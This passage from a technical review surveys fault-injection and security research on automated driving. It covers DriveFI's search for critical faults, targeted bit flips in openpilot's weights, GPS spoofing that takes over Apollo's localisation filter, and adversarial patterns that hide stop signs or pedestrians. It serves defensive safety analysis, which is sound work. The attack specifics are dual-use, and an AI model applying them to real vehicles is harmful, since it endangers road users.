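The map added 6.9 points and the uncertainty 2.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from restoring the kind of intermediate output that a modular pipeline has, although the map may also have helped by giving the network more to learn from during training. The form of the uncertainty also mattered, since a version that represented it only along the lines of a map, not across the whole surface, scored 59.02, slightly less than the basic network.

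These scores do not measure whether errors build up over time, because NAVSIM evaluates a planned path against recorded traffic that does not respond to the car. In closed-loop tests by Gao and colleagues, an end-to-end model's own driving led it into further errors, which suggests that joint training does not prevent errors from building up. Those tests disturbed the car's position rather than its sensors, so a stronger test would simulate dirt on the camera lens and let the network keep driving.

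### Which uncertainty is worth acting on

In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that most uncertainty is irrelevant to driving. In their view, uncertainty matters only when the possible scenes would lead to different plans. If the car cannot tell whether a distant object on the pavement is a bin or a postbox, for example, it will take the same path either way.

They apply this idea to a car that can ask a slower but more capable model on a remote server for help. Before asking, the system estimates the expected planning gain:

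EPG = E[(J(C₀) − J(C)) / J(C₀)]

J is the cost of the best plan for a scene. C₀ is a cautious version of the scene in which the software enlarges every obstacle to allow for its uncertain position. C is one of many possible true scenes, and E averages over them. Suppose the best plan for the cautious scene has a cost of 10. If there is a 30% chance that the obstacle is far enough to one side to permit a plan with a cost of 6, which is 40% lower, and the cost otherwise stays at 10, the expected gain is 0.3 × 40%, or 12%. The car asks for help only if the gain outweighs the drawbacks of asking and the answer is expected to arrive in time.

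In CARLA, Chen and colleagues compared this rule with making requests at fixed intervals. On a 110-metre route with four objects that the car's detector did not know, their rule needed two requests instead of four and cut the average time from 24.1 to 22.4 seconds. At a junction with a slow vehicle ahead, the car with their rule overtook instead of following and finished in 17.3 seconds instead of 23.4. But on a route with one unknown object or none, fixed intervals were faster by less than a second. The rule helped only when the timing of the request affected the route the car could take.

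The principle extends the sensitivities used in first-order propagation. Trying out whole scenes, as Chen and colleagues do, also captures abrupt changes in the plan, such as when a gap becomes wide enough to drive through.

Uncertainty that does not affect the current plan is still worth passing on. The perception stage usually cannot determine which uncertainty will matter, because that depends on a plan the car has not yet made. A monitor may also need the information for a later decision. Fog that leaves the next three seconds of driving unchanged may still be a reason to lower the maximum speed or prompt a driver to take over. If perception had filtered out the uncertainty caused by the fog as irrelevant, the warning would come later.

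The expected gain also cannot account for an object the system does not know about, such as a pedestrian the detector missed, because it averages only over possible positions of the obstacles already in the scene. With its threshold for flagging unfamiliar objects, the detector caught 61% of the unknown objects in the test images, and the other 39% would not have prompted a request. The formula measures how much caution the car could give up, so a possible scene that is worse than the cautious one lowers the average, even though it might be the best reason to make a request. Enlarging the obstacles makes such cases rare only if the stated uncertainty is large enough.

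In practice, the two positions are closer than the title of Chen and colleagues' paper suggests. Their perception stage passes the uncertain position of every detected obstacle to the planner, and the system decides afterwards which uncertainties are worth resolving. That order seems sound, since the planner has the information needed to judge relevance. But the planner must handle the uncertainty well, and the planners in the experiments by Shah and colleagues and by Deglurkar and colleagues did not always do so.

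### Simulated sensors and scripted traffic

According to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, CARLA's weather mainly affects the camera, while lidar and radar remain idealised. A simulated car can therefore drive through a downpour with perfect lidar data, so such an experiment will underestimate the effect of rain as a common cause of degradation across sensors. The paper adds models of rain and fog to the lidar data but leaves the radar data unchanged, on the grounds that modelling radar degradation without a validated physical model would be speculative.

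The driving experiments simplify perception even more. Shah and colleagues' tests start from recorded positions of road users, not from images. Grabowsky and colleagues deleted whole vehicles, whereas a real detector in rain is more likely to miss an object in some images and detect it in others. Chen and colleagues added no sensing delay. A delay of 0.2 seconds would reduce the safety margin by 1.2 metres at their top target speed of 6 m/s, and by about 7 metres at motorway speeds.

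Scripted traffic also limits the results. The unknown vehicle in Chen and colleagues' junction test moved at a constant 4 m/s, and the vehicles ahead of Grabowsky and colleagues' agent braked in a regular pattern that an agent could learn. The vehicles in nuPlan do react, but if simulated drivers always make room for a car that cuts in, they hide its mistakes. Such tests are more useful for comparing designs under identical conditions than for estimating how often a car would crash.

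The results also cannot simply be combined to estimate how darkness affects driving. Mahin and colleagues measured how darkness affects detection, and Shah and colleagues measured how different predictions affect driving, but the predictors in the second experiment did not use output from the detectors in the first. A 54% loss of detection accuracy might reduce safety by much less if the car detects most pedestrians in a later image, or by more if it misses the same pedestrian every time.

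## Fault-injection experiments: which errors reach the wheels

In fault injection, engineers corrupt a value inside a complete driving system while it runs to find out which errors change the car's motion. They first record the car's motion on an undisturbed simulated drive. They then repeat the drive, overwrite one value at a chosen moment (for example, changing the distance to the car ahead from 30 metres to 60) and let the system continue. If the car moves as before, a later stage has masked the error. If it brakes late or leaves its lane, the injected error is the likely cause, as long as undisturbed drives do not differ from each other by as much.

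*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) applied fault injection to an end-to-end network that drove in the CARLA simulator using a single front camera. The tool can corrupt sensor data, flip bits in hardware, add noise to the network's weights, and delay or drop its commands. With sensor faults, the car completed fewer routes in the time allowed and committed more traffic violations per kilometre, and both results varied more between tests. Violations also rose as the researchers lengthened the delay between the network's output and the car's response, up to 30 frames, or 2 seconds. At 50 km/h a car travels 28 metres in that time, so the experiment confirms that delay is dangerous but is little help in judging how much delay a car can tolerate. The car also had no second sensor that could have masked a camera fault.

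### DriveFI: random faults and chosen ones

The group's next tool, DriveFI, tested two industrial systems designed for Level 4. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), NVIDIA's DriveAV drove three simulated motorway scenarios and Baidu's Apollo 3.0 drove three urban ones, with two cameras and a lidar.

The researchers first injected random faults into 2,400 runs of NVIDIA's system by flipping bits in the results of randomly chosen instructions on the graphics processor. Only 1.93% of these injections led to a wrong steering, throttle or brake command, and the system recovered every time. In total, about 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no safety hazard, which the researchers defined as coming within a metre of the nearest obstacle ahead or leaving the lane.

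Only 1.93% of the 2,400 bit flips, or about 46, produced wrong commands, so the absence of hazards among them is less conclusive than the total suggests. If 6% of wrong commands led to a hazard, a set of 46 would still include no hazards about one time in 17. Another 7.35% of the bit flips, almost four times as many, made the driving software crash or hang, and each of these failures would force an abrupt change of mode. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to deal with them but did not test that.

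Random faults rarely occur at a dangerous moment, so DriveFI also searches for such moments. It calculates the safety margin δ (free distance minus stopping distance) along the road and sideways, counting the lane's edges as obstacles.

In the paper's throttle example, a car is travelling at 33.5 m/s (about 120 km/h) on a motorway and accelerating when a human driver moves into its lane. This cuts the margin from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car speeds up, the margin falls below zero, and even maximum braking cannot prevent a collision.

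The stopping formula shows how much the timing matters. If the car can brake at 6 m/s² and the free distance stays the same, an extra 0.36 m/s of speed uses up a 2-metre margin, while a 20-metre margin takes an extra 3.4 m/s. A throttle fault that adds 1 m/s² of acceleration would therefore have to last more than three seconds to use up the margin before the lane change, but only about a third of a second after it.

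To find such moments without simulating every possible fault, DriveFI uses a Bayesian network, a model that links variables by conditional probabilities. The variables include the planned throttle, the throttle command and the car's speed at three successive time steps, and the links follow the flow of data through the driving software. The network gives each variable a normal distribution around a weighted sum of the variables that feed into it. Jha and colleagues estimated the weights from undisturbed drives and drives with random faults. DriveFI then selects the set of critical faults

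F_crit = {f : δ > 0 and δ̂_do(f) ≤ 0}

Here f is a candidate fault, δ is the margin in the undisturbed drive and δ̂_do(f) is the predicted margin just after the fault. do(f) means that the network fixes the corrupted variable at its false value, whatever its inputs, and recalculates only the variables that depend on it. DriveFI calculates the new stopping distance from the most likely new speed, heading and steering angle. A fault is critical if the car was safe without it and would be unsafe with it.

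The researchers used this method on Apollo with 41 types of fault, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle. Each urban drive had 2,400 scenes (single camera frames), which gives 98,400 candidate faults per drive. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days for one drive. DriveFI selected 561 critical faults from the three drives in under four hours. Simulating those faults took about 54 hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard.

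The critical faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 scenes. At the study's rate of 7.5 scenes a second, that is about nine seconds in 16 minutes of driving. One drive had no critical scenes because no other vehicles were in the car's lane. In the other two drives, the car was vulnerable when it first registered a pedestrian and when it began to brake. In one of them, it was also vulnerable in bends with no car ahead to follow, where losing the lane markings was enough to cause a hazard.

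Jha and colleagues describe 95% of the hazards as accidents involving a pedestrian, but they counted any approach within a metre, so some may have been near misses. The median closest distance in the guided tests was 0.32 metres. The 460 confirmed hazards, about one in 640 candidates, are a lower limit because the researchers did not simulate all the candidates that DriveFI rejected. The comparison with the random tests is also not entirely fair, since the random bit flips were all in NVIDIA's system and the guided faults were all in Baidu's.

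### Why most errors die out

Jha and colleagues give three reasons for the masking they observed. Production systems recalculate their outputs 60 to 100 times a second, so a brief error has little time to affect the car before fresh data replace it. Kalman filters and feedback control smooth out sudden jumps. In most scenes, nothing is close enough for a moment of wrong steering or throttle to matter.

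Rapid recalculation helps only if the error is brief, and the protection of an empty road ends when another vehicle or a pedestrian appears. The researchers therefore also injected errors that lasted 10 to 100 frames. In one run of NVIDIA's system, they corrupted the throttle for 30 frames, or about four seconds, and the system removed the extra speed by braking. In a run of Apollo, a throttle fault of the same length caused a hazard because it occurred so close to an obstacle that the car could not stop in time.

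Outputs differed in how often a lasting error brought the car closer to an obstacle, or further from the lane centre, than in any undisturbed run. In Apollo, this happened in 46% of runs with steering-angle errors and 43% with lane-classification errors, compared with 10% for obstacle classification and 7% for throttle. NVIDIA's system was less affected by missing lanes and obstacles, partly because a separate network detected drivable space. Redundancy can therefore mask a lasting error if the second component does not share it.

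The critical one-frame faults follow a similar pattern, in that an error is more likely to reach the wheels if it arises after the stage that would have corrected it. The most common targets for causing a collision were the throttle value (24% of the 561 faults), the input to the feedback controller (18%) and the obstacle class after sensor fusion (15%). DriveFI never selected the camera's classification of an object, which the system later combines with lidar data.

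These experiments leave out several things that matter on real roads. DriveFI's stopping-distance calculation ignores skidding, tyre condition, slopes and weather. In all six drives the car stayed in its lane with no vehicle behind it, so needless braking could not cause a rear-end collision. Each guided test corrupted only one value for one frame. DriveFI also limited its hardware faults to the processor, on the assumption that error-correcting codes protect the memory. The results do not give a crash rate because they do not include how often real hardware would produce each fault.

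### Errors that fresh data cannot remove

An error in a neural network's stored weights persists as new images arrive. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such errors in the driver-assistance system openpilot. They flipped two bits at a time because standard error-correcting codes can repair one wrong bit in a stored word but can only detect two.

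Flipping two randomly chosen bits caused no collisions. A search of the 100 most influential weights then identified the bits that would most distort the planned path. Flipping these caused a collision in 80.5% of runs when the timing was random and in 85.5% when a program timed the flips for a dangerous moment, such as a short gap to the car ahead. Timing mattered much less than the choice of bits, partly because a lasting error can persist until the car has little safety margin. The random times also came from a part of the drive when the car was already moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead, so the experiment understates the effect of timing.

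When two bits chosen to make the car steer right were flipped, the car left its lane after an average of 1.3 seconds. Drivers in the handover experiment by Gold and colleagues took 2.1 seconds to intervene, so a supervising driver might react too late to such a fault. However, such pairs are extremely rare among the more than 53 billion possible, so they are a greater concern in a deliberate attack than in an accidental fault. A system could reload its weights when the memory detects a double error.

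Damaged or misaligned sensors produce lasting errors too. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, injected 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of lidar fault into Apollo. For each type, they generated 100 traffic scenarios and used a search algorithm to find the fault's most harmful settings. They counted a violation only if the car drove safely in the same scenario without the fault.

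| Fault | Violations with faulty camera | Violations with faulty lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned out of alignment | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted from its position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

The figures are averages over ten repetitions. Apollo could use lidar data to correct for a misaligned camera, but it could not use camera data to correct for a misaligned lidar, because it relied on the lidar for distances. Mist on the camera lens caused 0.2 violations, compared with 34.2 for a broken lens, which distorts the outlines of objects.

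These counts do not measure how often a faulty sensor leads to a crash. The search targeted the worst settings, and violations included blocking other road users and failing to reach the destination as well as collisions. A safe stop caused by a lidar fault could therefore count as a violation.

Tian and colleagues also repeated some of the failures with a real car running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, turned the lidar and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. On average, the real car reproduced 60% of the selected failures with a covered lens, 82% with a turned lidar and 92% with strong light. This is good evidence that the simulated failures were not merely products of the simulator. But the researchers repeated only cases that had failed in simulation, so they could not find faults that the simulator wrongly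 showed to be harmless.

### Late and missing data

A correct value can also do harm if it arrives late. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (Weng and Yun, 2026) tested shorter delays than AVFI did, using a camera-based end-to-end network in CARLA. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the car completed at least 92% of its routes and collided in at most 25% of runs. At 150 milliseconds, collisions rose sharply. At 200 milliseconds, the car completed at most 8% of its routes and collided in 83–100% of runs.

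The longer stopping distance cannot explain such a steep decline, because at 10 m/s an extra 100 milliseconds adds only one metre. More likely, the network corrected its steering for a position the car had already left, which made the deviation grow. The exact threshold is uncertain because each setting had only 12 runs. For delays of 100 milliseconds or more, Weng and Yun also lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay, so the car received commands less often as well as later.

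Reducing delay can also make perception worse. The network ran faster on smaller images but missed more red lights, because traffic lights took up too few pixels. With larger images near traffic lights and smaller ones elsewhere, the car ran 15 red lights instead of 42.

*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports an average time from perception to decision of 522 milliseconds on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source modular system. Passing messages between programs took 369 of those milliseconds. Faster messaging cut the total to 290 milliseconds, so at 72 km/h the vehicle would travel over 4 metres less before each decision. Both totals are well above the delay at which Weng and Yun's car began to crash, but a modular system can keep correcting its steering with fresh measurements of its own motion while it processes older images, so a delay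 limit for one design does not carry over to another. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) concludes that existing methods improve timing in individual software layers, but no combination of them yet guarantees the safety of the whole system.

Some experiments include the timing of real hardware. In *ADDT* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the driving software runs on the kind of small computer that a car might carry, connected to a simulated road. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, report how often a modular system completed its task in ADDT when the computer lost some of the camera frames:

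| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

In the worst case, nine out of ten frames still arrived, but the car failed almost half of its overtaking manoeuvres. New frames made up for missing ones well when the car was following another vehicle, but much less well when it was overtaking, which depends on tracking several vehicles without interruption.

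### Several faults at once

ADDT also injected one, three or five bit flips into a single part of the software. Faults in the control software did the most harm, followed by faults in planning and then perception. This agrees with DriveFI's finding that errors in later stages are more likely to reach the wheels. The harm from control faults grew with the number of flips, especially in sharp turns and overtaking.

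Yuan and Kurdahi found the same order in tests written by a language model. Using the model cut the estimated time to prepare each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. Their tests don't independently confirm the order, because they corrected and trained the model using results from ADDT. Injecting more flips into one program is also different from injecting simultaneous faults into, say, a camera and a planner.

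Zhao and colleagues' openpilot experiment combined two kinds of wrong output. Unwanted acceleration by itself caused a collision in 44% of runs, unwanted left steering by itself in 97.5%, and the two together in 99%. The experiment cannot show whether the two errors amplify each other, since steering alone already caused a collision almost every time. Weaker faults would be a better test because they would leave room for the combination to raise the collision rate.

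*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes faults injected into a simulated engine and vehicle without an automated driving system. A delayed engine-speed signal combined with a stuck accelerator-pedal signal took the vehicle from safe to faulty operation. A delay in the pedal signal alone was harmless for the first two minutes but later caused unacceptable engine speeds, so even a single fault can be masked in one phase of a drive and not in another.

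Tian and colleagues considered simultaneous sensor faults rare and combined only faults with a common cause. Apollo handled some combinations because each sensor still supplied data that the other had lost. Strong light was much more dangerous because it both overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gives some support to the view that combined failures are rare. In its mathematical model, failures of the driving policy after correct detection dominated the risk, because perception and policy seldom failed in the same situation. But this result depends on the low rate of perception failures chosen for the model, and an average rate can hide a common cause such as heavy rain.

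Possenti, Cianca and colleagues found that earlier research had paid little attention to compound faults (*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Their open-source toolkit can corrupt camera, lidar and radar data in 94 ways, most of them for cameras and lidar, at four levels of severity. They demonstrated it on recorded drives, where corrupted data cannot change the car's path. To learn which combinations of faults reach the wheels, researchers would have to connect such a toolkit to a driving system in a closed loop and also vary the road's grip and the computing delay.

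## Security experiments: when a false signal changes the vehicle's path

In the tests with DriveFI, random errors did no harm because they rarely fell at a dangerous moment, but errors that the researchers chose by searching for such moments caused hazards. An attacker can likewise choose the error that misleads the software most, sustain it while the car is in range, and wait until the system is weakest. Failure rates from ordinary driving therefore do not reliably indicate the risk of an attack, which can deliberately blind two sensors that would rarely fail together by chance.

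The effect of interfering with one sensor depends on the error introduced. When Kumar and colleagues simulated dirt on a camera lens, the accuracy of their camera-lidar network fell by only about 3 percentage points. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) also interfered only with the camera, but used patterns designed to mislead the software. Detection accuracy in its tests of five camera-lidar networks fell from 0.824 to 0.353. The networks and test data differed, so the losses are not directly comparable, but an intact lidar evidently protects much less against deliberately misleading patterns than against dirt.

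### From a fooled detector to a missed stop

Such results describe the output of perception, and later stages may still mask the error. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs from a detector would make a car drive past the stop line. They filmed altered signs beside a real road and measured how often each detector missed them at each distance. They then removed detections at those rates in a simulator, where the car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers.

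The most effective attack had an average success rate of 71% against the detector over distances from 4 to 45 metres. Yet none of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40, 48 or 56 km/h), with ten runs at each speed. This is partly because the 71% overstates the attack's effect. That detector missed even an unaltered sign 66% of the time by the same measure, and could not find one at all beyond 20 metres.

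The tracker accounts for much of the rest. With settings from Apollo, a tracker adds an object to its list after four detections in a row and removes it after six misses in a row. One attack hid the sign in most images at 20 to 25 metres, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found it in 90% of them. If misses are independent, the probability of six in a row at that rate is about one in a million. The car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph, so the sign was on the list in time.

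The attacks failed because they worked at the wrong distances. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned them for the range where the car has to decide to brake, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. At 35 mph, the car needed about 20 metres to stop. One redesigned attack hid the sign in about 98% of images between 20 and 35 metres, and the car passed the stop line in every run.

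An existing attack that hides pedestrians needed no redesign to cause collisions:

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 0% | 10% | 60% |

The average collision rate was 47%, so an attack that fools a detector does sometimes cause the vehicle to collide. Speed makes a large difference because a faster car must detect the pedestrian from further away, where she takes up fewer pixels and the attack tends to work better.

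Weaker braking has the same effect as higher speed. At 35 mph, an existing stop-sign attack caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s². With braking limited to 3.4 m/s², the same attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The stopping distance had grown from about 20 metres to 36, so the car had to start braking at a range where the detector almost never found the altered sign, and the tracker could not always make up for the missed detections.

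The simulator removed detections at random, independently for each image. On a real road, consecutive images of an altered sign look similar, so misses probably come in longer runs and a tracker would drop the sign more often. The simulation may therefore understate the risk from the original attacks, which caused no violations in it.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on the sign recognition of commercial driver-assistance systems and found much lower success rates than expected. A likely reason is that these systems store a sign once they have recognised it. Suppose a car takes 30 images of a sign as it approaches, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each image. If the misses are independent, the car still has a 96% chance of recognising the sign at least once. But storing signs also makes a false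 sign more effective. If the software has only a 10% chance of accepting a false speed limit in each image, again independently, it has a 96% chance of accepting it at least once and then storing it.

### When a false position takes over

Localisation has a similar defence, because it combines several sources and discards readings that disagree too much with the rest. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, studied how well this protects Apollo against false satellite signals. Apollo's localisation software used a Kalman filter to combine satellite positions, motion sensors and matches between lidar data and a map. In one dimension, the filter discards a reading if

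(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.84

and otherwise moves its estimate by the fraction K = P / (P + R) of the difference. Here x is the estimated position, z is the new reading, and P and R are their stated variances. A filter that is unsure of its position has a large P, so it accepts readings from further away and also moves further towards them.

Suppose a false satellite reading is 40 centimetres to one side of the car's true position, with a stated standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A correct lidar reading follows, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres:

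| | Confident filter | Unsure filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| Largest difference accepted from the satellite | 22 cm | 44 cm |
| Response to the false reading | Discards it | Moves 32 cm towards it |
| Standard deviation afterwards | 5 cm | 9 cm |
| Largest difference then accepted from the lidar | 14 cm | 20 cm |
| Response to the correct lidar reading | Accepts it | Discards it |

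When the filter's estimated uncertainty is high, accepting the false reading lowers it, and the correct reading then looks like the outlier. If the lidar were still working poorly, with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres, the filter would accept the lidar reading but correct only about 8 centimetres of the 32-centimetre error.

Shen and colleagues found this effect in Apollo's own software. They searched for the largest error that false satellite positions could cause within ten seconds at different points in a four-minute recording of a real drive. In 76% of cases, the largest error was less than the roughly 90 centimetres that would take a car off a local road. In 14%, it exceeded 2 metres. In those cases the error grew exponentially, and the filter eventually rejected the lidar positions as outliers. On an artificial recording without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 centimetres.

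The artificial recording also had a simpler route, so this comparison alone does not prove that noise was responsible, but two further results support that explanation. In the real recording, the odds of a take-over were about 21 times as high when the filter's position uncertainty was high and about 12 times as high when the lidar's stated uncertainty was high. When the researchers raised only the lidar's uncertainty in the artificial recording, the false signal also caused a larger error. This is the clearest evidence that poor lidar matching and a false satellite position can compound. The first would normally make the car's position somewhat less accurate, and the filter would normally correct the second, but the two together can produce an error of metres.

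An occasional weakness is more likely to lead to failure when an attacker has more time. If each ten-second period independently had a 14% chance of being vulnerable, there would be an 84% chance of at least one vulnerable period in two minutes. With up to two minutes and the most favourable settings, the attack in the study caused an error large enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on each of six recordings, and one large enough to put it in the oncoming lane in at least 91%. Successful attacks took under 35 seconds on average.

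Feedback control cannot correct for such an error, because the controller steers by the false position. In designs like Apollo's, perception detected obstacles while localisation alone determined whether the car was on the road, so the car could leave the road even when perception worked perfectly. These results come from recorded sensor data and mainly from one system, though allowing for the car's steering response changed the attack's success rates by less than 4%. Checking the position against lane markings seen by the camera would add a source of information that a false satellite signal does not affect.

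### Lane centring that allows for its own uncertainty

Camera-based lane detection can be misled too. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) studied the driver-assistance system openpilot on roads with a pattern that looked like dirt to human drivers. As the car approached the pattern, the network's confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply. Openpilot's planner averaged the left line, the right line and a path that the network predicted directly, and it gave the lines less weight when confidence in them fell. This gave the predicted path more influence, but that path also bent out of the lane. The reweighting did not help because the same images had corrupted both the lines and the predicted path.

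Jiao and colleagues therefore changed perception, planning and control together. While confidence is high, openpilot drives as before. When confidence falls below a threshold, a second network estimates the uncertainty at 192 points along the lane lines:

σ²_total = σ²_data + σ²_model

The first term is the network's own estimate of the noise in the image, which is aleatory uncertainty. The second is epistemic, and the software estimates it from 20 runs with Monte Carlo dropout. The planner then moves each lane line inwards by one standard deviation. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the area it treats as safe narrows to a triangle ahead of the car. From the adjusted lines it calculates a cautious path, giving more weight to the less uncertain side, and mixes this with openpilot's original path:

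path = (1 − c) · cautious path + c · original path

Here c is the overall confidence in the lane lines, so when c is 0.3, the cautious path has 70% of the weight. The controller also uses the narrower lane, and the car brakes if it is going too fast. During short disturbances, the system can reuse the most confident output from the last seven images.

In a closed-loop simulator at 20 m/s, the researchers tested 12 combinations of the pattern's position and strength. With the original openpilot, the car drifted sideways by 0.8 to 1.2 metres, more than the 0.735 metres needed to leave a motorway lane. With the new version, it drifted by 0.1 to 0.4 metres, or 55–91% less. In a separate test on recorded motorway images, where the car's speed could not change, the reduction was about 67%, so most of the benefit probably came from the steering changes rather than from slowing down.

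The memory of past images can have helped only briefly, because seven images cover 0.35 seconds and one of the patterns was 96 metres long, which takes almost five seconds to drive over. The defence also needs a drop in confidence to trigger it, and Jiao and colleagues did not test an attack designed to bend the lane lines while keeping confidence high. They report that the new version stayed centred on unaltered roads, but not how often faded lines or glare would make it brake.

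### Several causes of one missed object

Fused perception protects against an attack on one sensor only if another still detects the object. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged the assumption that an attacker cannot mislead all the sensors at once. Their attack deliberately gave the camera and lidar a common cause of failure, and it succeeded in over 90% of cases across several types of object and fusion software.

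Ordinary objects can cause several detectors to fail at once without an attacker. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, traced failures in Autoware using a kind of reverse fault injection. They reran a failed drive in a simulator and replaced a suspected component's output with the correct one. If the failure disappeared, that component was a cause.

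In five of seven groups of missed objects that Autoware's developers had confirmed, the object disappeared only because two or three detection routes failed at the same time. In one case, a neural network did not recognise a cyclist close to a car because their laser points overlapped. A separate program that groups nearby points merged the two into one object. Correcting either route was enough to make the cyclist reappear. The two routes used different methods but relied on the same lidar points.

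A real test car had similar failures. It missed a pedestrian standing 13 metres ahead next to a parked car, and a traffic cone 10 metres ahead. In a replay with corrected outputs, the software detected both.

When a failure has more than one cause, investigators who stop at the first will miss the others. In simulations with two injected faults, the new method identified 90% of the faulty components on average. Three other methods found 43–50%, partly because some of them stop searching too early or rule out components that contributed. Similarly, after a suspected attack, repairing only the component that the attacker misled may leave a second weakness in place.

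### Needless stops and the cost of checking

Making a car detect an object that isn't there can be as useful to an attacker as hiding a real one. If the car brakes hard for the false object, it may cause a rear-end collision. A driver following at 20 m/s who takes two seconds to react needs a gap of 40 metres, even if both cars brake equally hard. Repeated stops could also block a road without any collision.

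Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and mapped how errors pass from stage to stage. They conclude that it remains difficult to create a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar, which is close enough to cause hard braking directly. A false moving object further away can also cause hard braking, because the tracker keeps following it through gaps in detection and the prediction stage extends its path until it crosses the car's. The stages that mask brief errors can therefore amplify a persistent one. The maps show how errors can spread but not how likely they are to do so, and they leave out end-to-end systems.

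Two of the Autoware failures caused needless stops without any attack. In one test the car made an emergency stop for a roadside tree, and in another it stopped at a ramp instead of driving up it. The ramp failure occurred because the planner also read raw lidar points that had bypassed the filter and treated the slope as an obstacle, not because of a fault in object recognition. A check in the perception stage does not protect against data that reach the planner by another route.

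Requiring sensors to agree prevents many false objects but makes it easier to hide real ones. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of real objects and reports a false one in 1% of scenes, with independent errors. An attacker who fully controls one sensor could then expect these success rates:

| Rule for accepting an object | Real objects missed, no attack | False objects, no attack | Attacker hides an object | Attacker inserts an object |
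|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors detects it | 0.25% | 2% | 5% | 100% |
| Both of two sensors detect it | 9.75% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| Two of three sensors detect it | 0.7% | 0.03% | 9.75% | 2% |

The three-sensor rule is a good compromise when an attack targets only one sensor. It gives much less protection if the attacker can mislead two sensors, or if heavy rain has already disabled one.

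Checks on measured values also trade off rejecting genuine readings against accepting false ones. Apollo's limit of 3.84 corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations, so it discards about 5% of genuine readings if their errors are normally distributed. A limit of three standard deviations would discard only 0.3%, but a false reading could then be about 50% further from the estimate and still pass. Stricter limits are not always safer, because Apollo's filter sometimes discarded the genuine lidar reading and kept the false satellite position.

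Timing differences between sensors make their data harder to compare. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* that small delays between camera and lidar data severely degrade fused perception, even though each sensor's data are genuine. If an oncoming car approaches at a combined speed of 30 m/s, a 0.1-second delay puts the camera and lidar positions for that car 3 metres apart. A strict consistency check would report a conflict, but a looser one might let the system combine the two positions into a wrong one. Comparing time stamps would detect the delay directly, unless the attacker could also alter them.

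Some defences can act before fusion. Newer lidars can check the timing of returning pulses or encode their own pulses to recognise false ones. But *SoK* (Khan and Islam, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on perception, identifies the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as a research gap. The review also found little testing on real roads and a bias towards short evaluations. Short tests are a particular problem when studying attacks like the one on Apollo's localisation, where the attacker may have to wait for the system to become vulnerable.

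When a car detects that its sensors disagree, slowing down is usually a better first response than stopping at once, because it reduces the stopping distance whichever sensor is wrong. If the car stops at once, an attacker can force a stop merely by creating a disagreement. A false alarm is less disruptive if the car increases its stated uncertainty and slows down, but this gives a real attack more time to work.

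### False messages between vehicles

Messages from other vehicles can describe things that a car's own sensors cannot yet detect, so the car cannot check these messages against its own measurements until the place they describe comes into view. A false warning of a crash around a bend could make the car brake for no reason, and a false report of a clear road could make it brake too late.

Checking messages also takes computing time. *Cyber-security Aware Traffic Flow Modeling and Data Processing Power Optimization* (Khalajiolyaie, 2025) models a car that receives a flood of correctly formatted but misleading messages. The messages pass through two queues, one for checking them and one for making control decisions. As the share of malicious messages grows, the car has to use more of its computing power for checking and responds more slowly.

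In a simple queue with random arrivals, the delay can grow abruptly. If a computer can check 100 messages a second on average and 80 arrive, each message spends an average of 1/(100 − 80) seconds, or 50 milliseconds, waiting and being checked. If 95 arrive, the average is 200 milliseconds. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 1 metre in 50 milliseconds and 4 metres in 200.

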